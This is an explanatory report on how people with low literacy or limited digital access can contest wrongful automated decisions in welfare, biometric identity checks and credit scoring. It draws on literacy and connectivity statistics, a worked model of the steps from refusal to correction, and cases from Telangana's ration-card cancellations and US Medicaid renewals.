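# Contesting automated decisions with low literacy or limited digital access

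## The people and the systems concerned

An automated decision is one that software makes wholly or mainly on its own, by applying fixed rules, matching databases or running a model learned from past cases. Governments use automated decisions to grant or refuse welfare payments and to check the identity of people who collect subsidised food. Lenders use them to approve or refuse loans. Some refusals are wrongful, meaning that they deny a person something they have a right to or qualify for. Recourse is the whole process of getting a wrong decision corrected, including payment of what the person lost. A decision is contestable if the affected person can, in practice, challenge it and get it corrected if it is wrong.

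In many programmes, people need to use text and screens to contest an automated decision. They learn of a refusal by letter or text message, appeal on a website, and log in with a code sent to a mobile phone. People with low literacy cannot read and use the text that these steps require. People with limited digital access lack a device, a phone of their own, a connection, money for data, or the skill to use the technology. Either difficulty can end an appeal before anyone has considered its merits.

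### Literacy

UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, counts people as literate if they can read and write a simple sentence about their daily life. In 2024, 739 million adults and young people lacked basic literacy, two-thirds of them women, according to *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*, a page from the UN's economic and social department (UN DESA). Most of the 739 million live in sub-Saharan Africa and in Central and Southern Asia. UNDP's *The words that change lives* (2026) still used this count in September 2026. A UNESCO report quoted in Global Issues' *UNESCO urges a modern rethink of the right to learn* (2025) gives 762 million, so the total is uncertain by at least about 20 million.

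Neither number shows how many people could manage an appeal. According to Our World in Data's *Literacy rates among adults* (2026), UNESCO's test does not show whether a person can fill in a job application or follow written health instructions. Dealing with a refusal letter is much closer to those tasks, which are better measured on a scale than by dividing people into readers and non-readers.

The 2023 Survey of Adult Skills by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tested people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies and scored their literacy on a scale from 0 to 500 points. The table combines the levels and shares from the OECD's *Adult literacy skills* with the score bands from its *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*.

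| Level | Points | Share of adults, OECD average | What adults at this level can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below Level 1 | under 176 | 26% together with Level 1 | Short, simple sentences at best |
| Level 1 | 176 to under 226 | 26% together with the level below | Short texts and tidy lists in which the information is clearly marked |
| Levels 2 and 3 | 226 to under 326 | about 62% | Moderately complex texts, including documents of several pages and simple tables |
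| Levels 4 and 5 | 326 and above | 12% | Long, dense texts with hidden or implied meanings |

A typical refusal letter gives a reason, cites a regulation, sets a deadline and names an office, sometimes over two pages. By these descriptions, reading it probably requires at least Level 2 literacy. About a quarter of adults in the surveyed OECD countries read below that level, from 10 per cent in Japan to 53 per cent in Chile. Understanding an income limit or a credit score also requires numeracy. OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* reports that 31 per cent of adults are at or below Level 1 in either literacy or numeracy. Adults in this group typically struggle to follow simple instructions or complete a basic form. They are also more likely than others to need a welfare payment, because three in ten are outside the labour market, compared with two in ten adults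 with medium skills, and those who work earn less.

OECD's *Do countries face different low-skill challenges?* found that most adults with low literacy judge simple sentences correctly, but slowly and with more mistakes. Adults at Level 1 took about six seconds per sentence, compared with four for the best readers. A person may therefore be able to understand each sentence of a letter and still overlook the one that gives the deadline.

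People can also struggle to read official letters because they don't know the language well. Interviewers in the 2023 survey gave a short questionnaire, available in 43 languages, to people who could not take part in the language of the test. Nine in ten of these people were born abroad, and 31 per cent had education beyond secondary school. An engineer who arrived last year, for example, can struggle to read a benefits letter without having the other difficulties usually associated with low literacy.

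The OECD figures probably understate how many people would struggle to contest a decision because of low literacy. They leave out everyone over 65, although pensions are among the payments affected and reading skill falls with age. They also leave out almost all of the countries that, according to UNESCO, are home to most of the adults who cannot read at all.

### Phones, data and skills

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026) estimates that about 2 billion people, or about a quarter of the world's population, are offline in 2026. In high-income countries 93 per cent of people use the internet, compared with 32 per cent in low-income countries. Internet use is also lower in the countryside than in towns (63 against 82 per cent) and slightly lower among women than men.

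Many people who are online still need help to use public services there. In Britain, nearly one in five people cannot use digital government services without support, according to the Digital Poverty Alliance's *DPA report reveals barriers to digital government services*, which draws on a representative survey of more than 2,000 people. Cognizant, a technology company that works for public bodies, paid for the research. Far fewer people have no connection at all. The UK government's *Digital Inclusion Action Plan* (2026) puts the number at 1.6 million, and *Digital Nation 2026* (2026), from the digital inclusion charity Good Things Foundation, counts 2.2 million people offline. Most people who need help with an online service must therefore already have some kind of connection, and what they lack varies.

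Some people affected by automated decisions have no phone. Worldwide, 84 per cent of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone, but in low-income countries only 57 per cent do. People without one miss refusals sent by text message and often cannot log in to appeal. Digitunity, a group that campaigns for computer ownership, reports in *32.9 Million People Can’t Access Critical US Government Services* that an online account with the US Social Security Administration requires a personal email address and a second login step by phone or authenticator app.

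Others share a phone with a spouse, a parent or a neighbour. Statistics hide this, because someone who occasionally goes online on a relative's handset can still count as an internet user. Sharing a phone makes it much harder to contest a decision. The refusal reaches whoever is holding the phone, the login code expires before the applicant sees it, and the phone's owner learns about private matters such as debt or a disability. People who leave the whole task to someone else face similar problems. Good Things Foundation's *Three-quarters of adults facing digital barriers are of working age* reports that more than 2.2 million British adults depend on others to go online for them.

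A third difficulty is mobile data. About 97 per cent of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G network, so lack of coverage explains only a small part of the 2 billion, and price explains more. In the least developed countries, the median price of a basic mobile data package is 6.1 per cent of average income per head, three times the usual affordability target of 2 per cent. People in rich countries run out of data too, and Rural Services Network's *When Data Decides Access* (2026) mentions that this can happen halfway through managing a welfare claim. Over a million British adults rely entirely on WiFi outside the home, which makes it awkward to upload private documents such as bank statements. Some people in the Digital Poverty Alliance's research did not want to handle personal data in public, according to Computer Weekly's *Digital government services increase accessibility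 gap*.

Lack of skill is another barrier. Good Things Foundation counts 8 million British adults without basic digital skills. In the Digital Poverty Alliance's survey, 58 per cent of respondents had experienced login problems. According to Age UK's *Digital Done Right* (2026), many older people cannot manage several complicated passwords, a touchscreen that needs steady fingers, and procedures that keep changing. The charity adds that organisations advertise some of their offline alternatives only online. Age is a poor guide to who will struggle, though, because respondents aged 18 to 24 reported some of the greatest barriers of any group. Computer Weekly suggests that this is because they rely on phones, while many forms need a large screen and a keyboard.

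### Welfare: matching an application against databases

A welfare check tests whether an applicant meets the conditions of a grant. The applicant enters a name, an identity number and a bank account. Software looks up the identity number in the population register to confirm that the person exists, is alive and is the right age. It then searches for it in other databases, such as tax records, public payrolls, unemployment insurance and lists of other grant recipients. In some programmes, banks also report how much money came into the account during the month, and the software compares the total with an income limit. Failing one condition is enough for a refusal. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant largely works this way, using fixed rules and database matches.

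Most wrongful refusals come from the records. An employer may not have reported that a job ended, or a clerk may have mistyped one digit of an identity number, which attaches a stranger's salary to the applicant. An accurate bank record can also mislead. Suppose the income limit is 600 a month, and a woman who earns 450 receives 200 from her sister towards a funeral. The software adds the two deposits to get 650 and refuses the grant, although the gift was not income in the ordinary sense.

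The woman sees the notice, the message from which a person learns of a decision and how to challenge it. Here it may contain only the word "declined" and a short reason, such as "other income found". It need not identify the deposit, the month or the bank. To answer it, she would have to guess which payment counted against her and then find a document showing what it was for.

### Identity: comparing a scan with a stored record

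Biometric authentication checks a claimed identity by comparing a fingerprint, iris or face with a stored record. At enrolment, a scanner takes an image, and software reduces it to a template, a compact list of features. For a fingerprint, these are typically the points where ridges end or divide. Later, for instance at a ration shop, the person gives an identity number and places a finger on a reader. The software makes a second template, compares it with the one on file under that number and calculates a similarity score. If the score reaches a set threshold, the person passes. India's Aadhaar, the largest such system, makes this kind of comparison.

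Two scans of the same finger are never identical, so any threshold produces errors of both kinds:

- The false rejection rate is the probability that *s* < *t* when the right person is at the scanner.
- The false acceptance rate is the probability that *s* ≥ *t* when somebody else is.

Raising the threshold *t* keeps out more impostors but also turns away more legitimate beneficiaries, and lowering it does the reverse. Whoever sets the threshold decides how to divide the errors between the programme and its beneficiaries, whether the comparison uses a hand-written formula or a learned model, as in most current face recognition.

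Fingerprint checks wrongly reject some people more often than others. Manual work wears down the ridges of a finger, and ageing makes them fainter. A second attempt helps someone who placed a finger badly, but it does little for a bricklayer whose scans all score below the threshold. A poor image taken at enrolment also causes repeated rejections. The check can also fail before any comparison takes place if the fingerprint reader cannot connect to the central database.

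The person at the counter sees very little of this. A red light or an error code appears, usually on a device that faces the shopkeeper, who says that the finger "did not work". Often there is no letter or reference number, and the person may not realise that this was a decision rather than a temporary fault. Getting the food then depends on a fallback procedure, which is another way to prove identity or entitlement when the automated check fails.

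### Credit: turning records into points

A credit score predicts whether a borrower will repay. A lender or scoring company builds one by using a statistical program to find which facts in the records of many past loans went together with repayment. Each fact then adds or subtracts a set number of points. For example, years without a missed payment add points, and a recent default subtracts them. When someone applies, software fetches their records from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment histories. The software then adds up the points and compares the total with a cut-off.

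The points usually stand for odds. In a common design the score is

score = *A* + *B* × ln(odds of repayment),

where the designers choose *A* and *B* so that, say, every 20 points double the odds. Suppose 600 points correspond to odds of 30 to 1, and the lender sets the cut-off there. At 580 points the odds are 15 to 1. The lender thus turns down everyone with 580 points, although fifteen out of sixteen of them would have repaid.

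That arithmetic separates two complaints that a refused borrower may confuse. If a bureau still lists a debt that the borrower paid off, and the mistake lowers the score by 35 points, then a score of 580 should have been 615. The refusal was wrongful, and the borrower can prove it with a receipt. But if every record is correct, the borrower may be one of the fifteen and have nothing to correct, because the prediction was about a group and the lender's rule excluded that group. People who have always dealt in cash are in a similar position, because their files are nearly empty and a low score may reflect missing evidence rather than bad conduct.

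The refused person sees a short message on a phone or on paper, perhaps with a stock reason such as "insufficient credit history". The message may omit the score and usually omits the cut-off.

### Fixed rules and learned models

A fixed rule is a condition that people wrote in advance, such as "refuse if monthly deposits exceed 600". A learned model takes its weights from past cases. A fixed rule can be just as hard for the person refused to challenge, although public debate about automated decisions often concentrates on learned models because they are considered hard to explain.

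The case of the woman with the funeral money shows why. The decision took one addition and one comparison, but she cannot check them because she does not know the limit or that gifts count towards it, and the list of deposits behind the refusal is in a government file she cannot see. The clerk at the local office may not be able to do more if the clerk's screen shows the same few words and has no button to reverse the result. A refusal from a learned model would have looked much the same to her.

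Someone who obtains a fixed rule and the records can repeat the calculation by hand and identify the exact deposit that caused the refusal. A simple credit scorecard allows this too, even though its points come from data. With a complex learned model, even a full set of records may not show which one determined the result, or whether the model gave it a reasonable weight. A fixed rule therefore helps an adviser or judge who has the file, but many people who are refused never get their case to that stage.

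## What makes a decision contestable

Contestability, as defined earlier, requires more than a legal right to appeal. A man who has the right to appeal on a website cannot contest the decision if he has no phone to receive the login code.

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) define contestability narrowly, as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information must show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but not necessarily to overturn the decision. They treat legal safeguards as background conditions. They contrast their definition with a broader one by Kars Alfrink and colleagues, which includes the possibility of human intervention and covers illegitimate or unjust decisions as well as mistaken ones.

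The narrow definition suits someone who designs explanations, because it isolates what an explanation has to achieve. It is less useful for people with low literacy, whose challenges can fail because the background conditions are not met, for example when nobody has read them the letter or the appeals office is a day's journey away.

### Explainability and accountability

Explainability is the extent to which people can understand how a system reached its result. It helps people contest a decision, but they also need a system that supports appeals. According to *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021), Kristen Vaccaro and Karrie Karahalios argued in a 2017 workshop paper that understanding a decision is necessary but not enough. Their paper covered how people challenge decisions in court, in credit scoring and in insurance.

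Explanations of learned models have a further weakness, which Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, set out formally. Applied to a loan, their framework separates three ways of deciding:

- With perfect foresight, the lender would approve everyone who is going to repay.
- With perfect statistics, the lender would approve an applicant if *p*(*x*) > *τ*. Here *x* stands for the applicant's true circumstances, *p*(*x*) for the probability that someone in those circumstances repays, and *τ* for the cut-off.
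- In reality, the lender approves an applicant if *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*, where *x̃* is what the records show and *p̂* is the model's estimate.

Suppose the borrower with 580 points in the earlier example would have repaid, and the records and odds are accurate. A lender who knew the borrower would repay would have approved the loan, but a lender relying on even perfect statistics would have refused it because the odds are below the cut-off. If a record is mistaken or the model is poor, the refusal can be wrong even by the lender's own statistical standard.

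Common explanations reveal little about whether a particular decision was mistaken. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances. This odd result suggests that the model makes mistakes about people like the applicant, but it does not establish that this refusal was one of them. Freiesleben and colleagues find the same limit in counterfactual explanations, which describe what changes would have led to a different outcome.

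Some argue that certain evidence should lead a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards. This evidence may show that the records contain a wrong value, that the lender overlooked a fact that outweighs the prediction, or that equally well-supported models disagree about the applicant. People who cannot read an explanation may still have a receipt or payslip that proves a wrong value or an overlooked fact. They can hardly prove that models disagree, because someone would first have to train the other models on the lender's data.

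Accountability is an organisation's duty to answer for its system to someone who can demand changes, such as a court, an auditor or a parliament. It usually concerns the system as a whole, while contestability concerns one person's case. In Australia, the "robodebt" scheme matched welfare payments against tax returns and automatically raised debts for four years. People could appeal to a tribunal, which overturned some of the debts because of faults in the whole scheme. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) recounts that the government kept using the scheme anyway, and conceded that it was unlawful only after a class action. Conversely, an auditor may get a faulty rule repaired for future applicants while nobody repays people who have already lost money.

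### Algorithmic recourse

Machine-learning researchers use "algorithmic recourse" to mean a person's ability to change a model's decision by changing the facts that go into it. They call a list of such changes a flipset. Recourse in this sense does not include getting a wrong decision corrected.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, give the example of a university that admits an applicant if

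0.5 × (test score / 1500) + 0.5 × (grade average / 3) ≥ 1.

An applicant with a test score of 1200 and a grade average of 3.0 gets a total of 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, which is too low. The flipset advises raising the test score to 1500 or the grade average to 3.6. This advice depends on the 1200 being correct. If the applicant scored 1500 and a clerk mistyped the number, retaking the test would waste months. The applicant instead needs someone to correct the record, which Venkatasubramanian and Alfano call an appeal.

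Algorithmic recourse assumes that the decision was right. Huang and Grote describe it as forward-looking and cooperative, since the person accepts the result and wants a better one next time. Someone who contests a decision wants to change a past result, and their relationship with the organisation is adversarial. The organisation may have reasons to hide an error, because admitting one can reduce trust in it or make it liable.

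A person who receives only a flipset, a list of changes that would reverse the decision, may conclude that a wrongful refusal was deserved. To prevent this, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose a notice that lists the changes, gives a deadline for making them, and names an authority to contact if the person's profile should already reflect them. A written notice like this requires readers to compare a list of attributes with their own circumstances and then choose between two procedures. Adults at Level 1 on the OECD's literacy scale would probably struggle with it.

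### The chain from refusal to correction

Several things have to happen before an appeal puts a wrongful refusal right. The person has to learn of the refusal, understand it well enough to suspect a mistake, reach a channel that accepts appeals, and file one. The organisation then has to correct the error and pay what the person lost. The share of wrongful refusals that end in a correction is a product of conditional probabilities:

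share corrected = P(N) × P(U | N) × P(C | N, U) × P(F | N, U, C) × P(R | N, U, C, F)

The letters stand for the links in the table. The bar means "given that", so each rate applies only to people who got through all the earlier links. The rates are invented.

| Link | Invented rate | People left, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| N: the person learns of the refusal | 0.7 | 7,000 |
| U: the person understands it | 0.5 | 3,500 |
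| C: the person reaches a channel | 0.4 | 1,400 |
| F: the person files an appeal | 0.5 | 700 |
| R: the organisation corrects the error | 0.3 | 210 |

Only 2.1 per cent of the wrongful refusals end in a correction, although each rate is at least 0.3. An official looking at the appeal statistics would see 210 successes among 700 appeals, but not the other 9,300 people who were wrongly refused.

Improving only one link has a limited effect. If everybody learned of the refusal, the number of corrections would rise from 210 to 300. Perfect access to a channel would raise it to 525, and reviewers who never missed an error would raise it to 700, which would still leave 93 per cent of the wrongful refusals in place. Adding ten percentage points to every link would produce 576 corrections, more than perfecting any one of the first four. If every link were at 0.8, there would be 3,277 corrections.

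If only one link can improve, a gain of the same number of percentage points raises the total most where the rate is lowest. Adding ten points to the correction rate brings the total to 280, while adding ten points to the notice rate brings it to 240.

The averages also don't show whose decisions get corrected. Suppose half of the 10,000 people read well and have a 0.8 chance of understanding the notice, while the other half read poorly and have a 0.2 chance. The average is still 0.5 and the total is still 210 corrections, but 168 go to good readers and 42 to poor readers. This assumes both groups do equally well at every other link, which is generous to poor readers because an appeal usually requires writing.

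For the same reason, a reform can achieve less than average rates would imply. Suppose a new text message reaches the 3,000 people who previously heard nothing. At the average rates, it would add 90 corrections. If only 20% of these people understand the message, it would add 36.

A helper can assist with several steps, as when a neighbour reads the letter aloud and comes along to the office. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins*, a summary of research on public services, reports that applicants were able to contest decisions because intermediaries accompanied them in this way. Some corrections need no appeal. For example, an agency that finds a fault in its database can search for every affected case and pay what it owes.

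### What an appeal costs

Some people drop out because continuing is too burdensome. Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan's 2018 book *Administrative Burden* divides such burdens into learning costs, compliance costs and psychological costs. Learning costs come from finding out what a programme offers and requires. Compliance costs are the time and money spent on forms, documents, travel and fees. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and the feeling of losing control over one's own affairs. The book is mainly about people's dealings with public programmes such as welfare and health insurance. An appeal can impose all three kinds of burden again on someone who already faced them when applying.

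Low literacy makes it harder to learn how to contest a decision because the person depends on others for basic information. Someone who cannot read the decision letter has to realise that it matters, find a person to read it, and rely on that person's summary. A good reader can find the deadline in the letter within a minute and search online if the letter is vague.

Compliance costs rise when people lack the skills a form requires, because they have to pay for help or ask someone they know. A letter-writer or an internet café charges a fee, and a relative may be free only at weekends, when the office is closed. A mistake in one box can mean a second journey.

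The psychological burden is harder to measure. People who ask for help have to admit to a neighbour or an official that they cannot read, which some have hidden for years. People who sign a form they cannot check may worry that a mistake in it will count against them later.

Such costs can stop someone with a good case. In money terms, an appeal is worth making if

*q* × *B* > *C*,

where *q* is the chance of success as the person sees it, *B* is the amount at stake and *C* is the cost of appealing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a payment of 600 is at stake and the chance of success seems to be 0.3, so that the expected gain is 180. An applicant who reads well loses a day's pay of 90 and spends 60 on fares and copies, 150 in total, and has reason to appeal. An applicant with an identical case who also has to pay a letter-writer 50 would spend 200, and has reason to give up.

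### "Few people appeal, so the system works"

Governments sometimes defend an automated system by pointing out that people can appeal. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, found that some had used this to resist oversight and reform, as Lyons and colleagues note. A related defence relies on the number of appeals:

1. People who receive a wrongful refusal know about it and realise that it may be wrong.
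2. People who realise this can appeal, and they do.
3. The number of appeals is therefore a good guide to the number of wrongful refusals.
4. Few people appeal.
5. Therefore few refusals are wrongful, and the system works.

The conclusion would be reasonable if people recognised wrongful refusals and acted on them, but they often have no way to tell that a refusal is wrong. The woman who lost her grant over the funeral money saw only the words "other income found". A bricklayer whose fingerprint fails at a ration shop may think the machine is broken.

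Not everyone who objects to a decision appeals it. In Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users about content moderation, 230 had appealed and 245 had chosen not to. According to Lyons and colleagues, some of the 245 did not know how to appeal, and others expected no reply. These people already used online platforms, so illiteracy is unlikely to explain why they did not appeal. Low stakes may be part of the reason, since a deleted post usually matters less than a month's grant, and the proportions may not carry over to welfare.

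Sometimes people cannot appeal at all. In 2020 Ofqual, a British exam regulator, used a fixed statistical formula to set grades after the pandemic prevented exams. A main criticism was that students had no appeal process, according to Pursuit (2021), a University of Melbourne magazine. A count of appeals would have shown none of this discontent, but critics protested in the streets, and teachers' assessments replaced the grades.

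The step from the number of appeals to the number of errors also fails as arithmetic. Leaving aside appeals by people whom the system refused correctly,

appeals = wrongful refusals × share of those people who file.

In the worked example, 7 per cent of the 10,000 people wrongly refused file an appeal, which makes 700 appeals. A system with 1,000 wrongful refusals and a 70 per cent appeal rate would also receive 700. You therefore can't tell from the number of appeals alone whether a system is fairly accurate or makes ten times as many mistakes.

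The most direct way to test whether few appeals mean few wrongful refusals is to audit a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. If auditors examined 1,000 of them and found 10 wrongful ones, that would be good evidence that wrongful refusals are rare. If they found 100, the error rate would be about 10 per cent, give or take two percentage points, and the small number of appeals would suggest that something is stopping people from appealing. The auditors would have to speak to applicants or look at their documents, because rereading the same database would reproduce its mistakes.

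An agency could also measure how many people get through each step by checking whether notices arrive, asking recipients to explain them in their own words, and counting the appeals that people begin but never finish. It would need separate results for people who read poorly. The success rate of appeals is a weaker measure because people who appeal may have unusually strong cases or be unusually confident. A low success rate can also mean either that most refusals were right or that reviewers were careless.

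### What people ask for, and who gets asked

Researchers have also asked what people would want from an appeal process. In 2019 the Australian government consulted the public on an AI ethics framework that included contestability as a principle, and published 116 of the submissions. Lyons and colleagues read them all and analysed the 65 that used terms such as "contest", "appeal" or "redress".

The submissions disagreed about whether contestability matters in itself or as a means to ends such as fairness or accountability. Most favoured procedures that already exist for human decisions, such as an internal review followed by an ombudsman, tribunal or court. Many called for a process that is clear, affordable and easy to reach, and some wanted lawyers, government bodies or other groups to be able to contest a decision on a person's behalf. None specified how someone would request a review,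 for example by computer or by letter. The method may determine whether people who cannot use a computer or write a letter are able to appeal.

Universities and companies wrote most of the submissions, and Lyons and colleagues acknowledge that many voices are missing, particularly those of vulnerable communities. This is partly because the government collected answers on a website, through a survey or an uploaded document, so people needed an internet connection and the ability to write, or someone to help them.

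In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) instead interviewed 21 individuals who had rented out their homes to tourists, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. The interviews were about a system that Amsterdam had designed but not put into use by January 2024. When someone reported a suspected illegal holiday rental, a machine-learning model would estimate the probability that the report was right, and officials would decide whether to investigate.

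Each participant saw an invented warning letter in plain language, which mentioned a possible penalty of up to 21,750 euros and allowed six weeks to object by phone. They also received an information sheet about the system. The sheet listed the features that had raised the risk score, such as "street code +3.87", but gave no evidence of an illegal rental.

All 21 participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and the list of features did not satisfy them. One asked for "concrete reasoning" instead of numbers. Those who knew little about AI were mostly uninterested in how the model worked because they did not see how they could use that information. Participants generally preferred a human reviewer, and many wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. They thought challenging the system itself was more feasible as a group. Many thought it unfair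 to have to prove their innocence after the system made a mistake, and a few wanted compensation for their time.

The participants were reacting to an imagined case, and a few said that they would not have read the information sheet outside the interview. All of them had at least a bachelor's degree and were used to digital platforms. Yurrita and colleagues classed seven of them as having low AI literacy, but this refers to knowledge of AI, not reading ability. If graduates with a plainly written letter want a third party to help them, people who cannot read the letter probably need help at least as much. The interviews do not show how they would prefer to hear the reason for a refusal, or whom they would trust to explain it.

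## Being told that a decision was made

Nobody can contest a decision without knowing about it. A notice therefore has to give at least four pieces of information:

- the decision itself, including whom it affects and when it takes effect
- the ground, meaning the condition that the person failed and the fact that counted against them
- the last day for a challenge
- the place to make one, such as an office or a phone number.

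An explanation goes further than a ground by showing how the system reached its result. "We cancelled your ration card because our records show that your husband owns a car" gives a ground. An explanation would add which database listed the car and why the software identified the owner as the woman's husband. She can start an appeal from the ground alone, because she knows whether he owns a car. A refusal based on income, like that of the woman with the funeral money, is harder to check, so the notice has to include the figures.

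Timing matters too. If the notice arrives before the payment stops, the person can object while still receiving it.

### Cancelled ration cards in Telangana

In India, a ration card entitles a poor household to buy subsidised grain. Between 2014 and 2019 the state of Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without any notice, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an investigation first published by Al Jazeera. In 2016 the state's food scheme began using Samagra Vedika, a system that combines records from as many as 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. The system did not cause the cancellations before 2016, and officials also cancelled cards for other reasons, such as the holder's death.

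The databases record names and addresses in different ways, so the software has to estimate which records belong to the same person. Amnesty International (2024) describes the usual steps of this technique, known as entity resolution:

1. The software cleans the records and groups those that might match. Telangana had more than 380 million records, which would make about 72 million billion pairs, far too many to compare one by one.
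2. Within each group, it compares pairs of records on details such as name, address and date of birth. A learned model estimates how likely it is that both describe the same person.
3. Pairs that score above a threshold count as a match, and the software gathers matching records into one profile.

Fixed rules then apply to the profile. A family does not qualify for a card if it owns a four-wheeled vehicle, if a member has a regular job or a business such as a shop, or if its income exceeds 150,000 rupees a year in the countryside or 200,000 in towns. The vehicle rule therefore depends on a learned model, which matches cars to their owners.

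As with fingerprints, a lower threshold catches more people who do not qualify and wrongly excludes more who do. Amnesty International argues that the state has a reason to accept wrongful exclusions because it must justify the system's cost by finding enough ineligible claimants. Amnesty could not measure the error rate. It spent a year preparing to test the supplier's general matching software, but the price was too high.

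One mistaken match affected Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living. The software confused her late husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. Officials could overrule the software if they gave reasons and evidence, but they rejected her application in 2021. A charity helped her obtain the car's registration number and trace the real owner. A notice that included the number would have spared her part of that search. Officials then admitted the error but refused her again because of the family's income, which the investigation found was below the limit. If the original notice had listed every ground for refusal, she could have answered both at once.

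*People left in lurch after Telangana government cancels ration cards in Hyderabad* (Mohan, 2020) reports that Ahmed Khan, an embroidery worker, learned his ration card had been cancelled when he went to the shop to buy his monthly ration. Nobody gave him a reason. The son of Fatima Begum, another card holder, repeatedly tried to meet officers at the ration office but wasn't given a reason either.

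A partial loss is even easier to miss, because someone who cannot read the shop's screen may notice only that they received less grain. The People's Archive of Rural India describes a man named Ali, in Anantapur district in neighbouring Andhra Pradesh, whose name disappeared from the list on the shop's machine while the other four names in his family remained. The dealer gives out grain according to the number of names, so the family's ration shrank.

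### What the re-check found

The activist SQ Masood challenged the cancellations in court on behalf of excluded families. In the Supreme Court of India's *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), two judges ordered field verification of all the cards the state had cancelled under a 2016 central government directive. They also told the state to consider card holders' objections without undue delay and to report under oath what checks it had made before the cancellations. According to *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* (Chowdhury, 2022), the judges' view at the hearing was that the state could not cancel cards before verification.

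The latest figures in the Pulitzer Center investigation run to July 2022:

| Stage | Number | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled cards | about 1,900,000 | |
| Applications for verification | 491,899 | 26% |
| Applications processed | 205,734 | 42% |
| Applications approved | 15,471 | 7.5% |

The investigation's conclusion that the state wrongfully rejected at least 7.5 per cent of the cards is too strong, because that figure covers only processed applications. The rate among all 1.9 million could be lower if people who applied had stronger cases than those who did not, or higher if the poorest families never heard of the re-check. Families' circumstances may also have changed since 2016, so an approval in 2022 does not prove that the original cancellation was wrong.

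Parasa (2024) cites a much smaller number, from a December 2023 newspaper report that officials had found around 983 cards eligible. The report may cover only Medchal district, where the state had cancelled 95,040 cards, in which case the share would be about 1 per cent. The government said that the software attached a vehicle or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. This is a different measure, since a family can also lose its card through a wrong income figure.

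Like an audit of refusals that nobody appealed, a field visit does not depend on the faulty database and can reach people who never complained. An officer who visited Bismillah Bee's three-room house would have seen how she lived. Telangana's published results show only part of this advantage, because they start from applications and so leave out families who did not know that they had lost their card or that they could ask for a check.

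Elsewhere in India, even this much information is scarce. The Wire reports that states cancelled 24.9 million ration cards between 2020 and October 2025. The Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food & Public Distribution told parliament it had no data on how many cards states had cancelled because of electronic identity checks.

### Medicaid renewals after the pandemic

Medicaid is the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. During the pandemic, states kept people enrolled without the usual checks, but from April 2023 they reviewed everyone's eligibility again. Software first searched existing records, such as wage data, and renewed people automatically if it found enough proof. Everyone else generally had to return a form and could lose their coverage if they did not.

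Tolbert and Corallo (2024), in *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes*, found that states renewed coverage for more than 56 million people and ended it for more than 25 million. About 17 million of those terminations (69 per cent) were procedural, meaning the person had not completed the renewal process and the state had not found that they no longer qualified. Fortune (2024) reported that the federal government had expected about 15 million people to lose coverage, nearly half of them for procedural reasons.

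InsuranceNewsNet's *Medicaid unwinding* explains that procedural terminations happen when the state has an old address, or when people do not understand the renewal papers or miss the deadline. Some people probably ignored the form because they had found other insurance, so unread or misunderstood forms caused at most 69 per cent of terminations, and possibly far fewer. Still, anyone who missed the form because of a wrong address or difficulty reading was likely to miss the termination letter for the same reason.

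Automatic renewal avoids the problem because it requires no reply. Of all renewals, 61 per cent were automatic, but the share was at least 90 per cent in North Carolina and at most 11 per cent in Texas. North Carolina removed fewer than 20 per cent of the people it reviewed, while Texas removed more than half. Other differences between the states also matter, since Pennsylvania renewed as few people automatically as Texas did but was not among the five states that removed more than half.

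### Letters that people cannot understand

In Florida, people who lost Medicaid because of their income took the state to court over the letters it sent them. The same mainframe computer had decided eligibility and produced the letters for 35 years, according to the State of Florida's *Motion to Stay Injunction Pending Appeal* (2026). A system that old almost certainly applies fixed rules. After a trial, a federal judge ruled in January 2026 that the letters violated the constitutional right to fair procedure. She called them "often so vague and general as to provide no reason at all", according to the Tampa Bay Times' *Florida failed to give due process to thousands kicked off Medicaid* (2026).

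The state had argued that a letter need not contain individual facts or explain the law, because the public is presumed to know the law and recipients could ask a call centre or local office for more information, according to the Florida Health Justice Project's *FHJP Court Victory* (2026). The judge found these other sources of information inadequate too. WLRN (2026) reports that she ordered new notices for roughly 500,000 people, which had to clearly state the financial reasons for the decision and whom it covered. Within a family, a mother may lose her coverage while her child keeps it. Future notices also had to include the household size and income that the state used.

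The case began in August 2023. An appeals court required Florida to send corrected notices by 1 May 2026 to people without coverage or else reinstate their coverage, according to the Florida Health Justice Project's *Eleventh Circuit Update in Florida Medicaid Notice Case* (2026), so some families waited more than two years for a usable reason. The same court upheld the ruling on 4 November 2026, according to the National Health Law Program's *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*.

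Good readers would have struggled with these letters as well, so a lower reading level alone would not have repaired them. Reading level usually means the score from a formula, such as the widely used Flesch–Kincaid grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The Flesch-Kincaid formula uses sentence length and syllables per word to estimate the year of American schooling needed to read a text. "Your income is too high" scores 0.5, and "We counted wages from a job at a bakery on Mill Road in March" scores 5.0. But only the second sentence lets someone who never worked at the bakery spot the mistake. An agency that aims only for a low score can delete the facts people need. A better test is to ask people who have difficulty reading to explain the letter in their own words.

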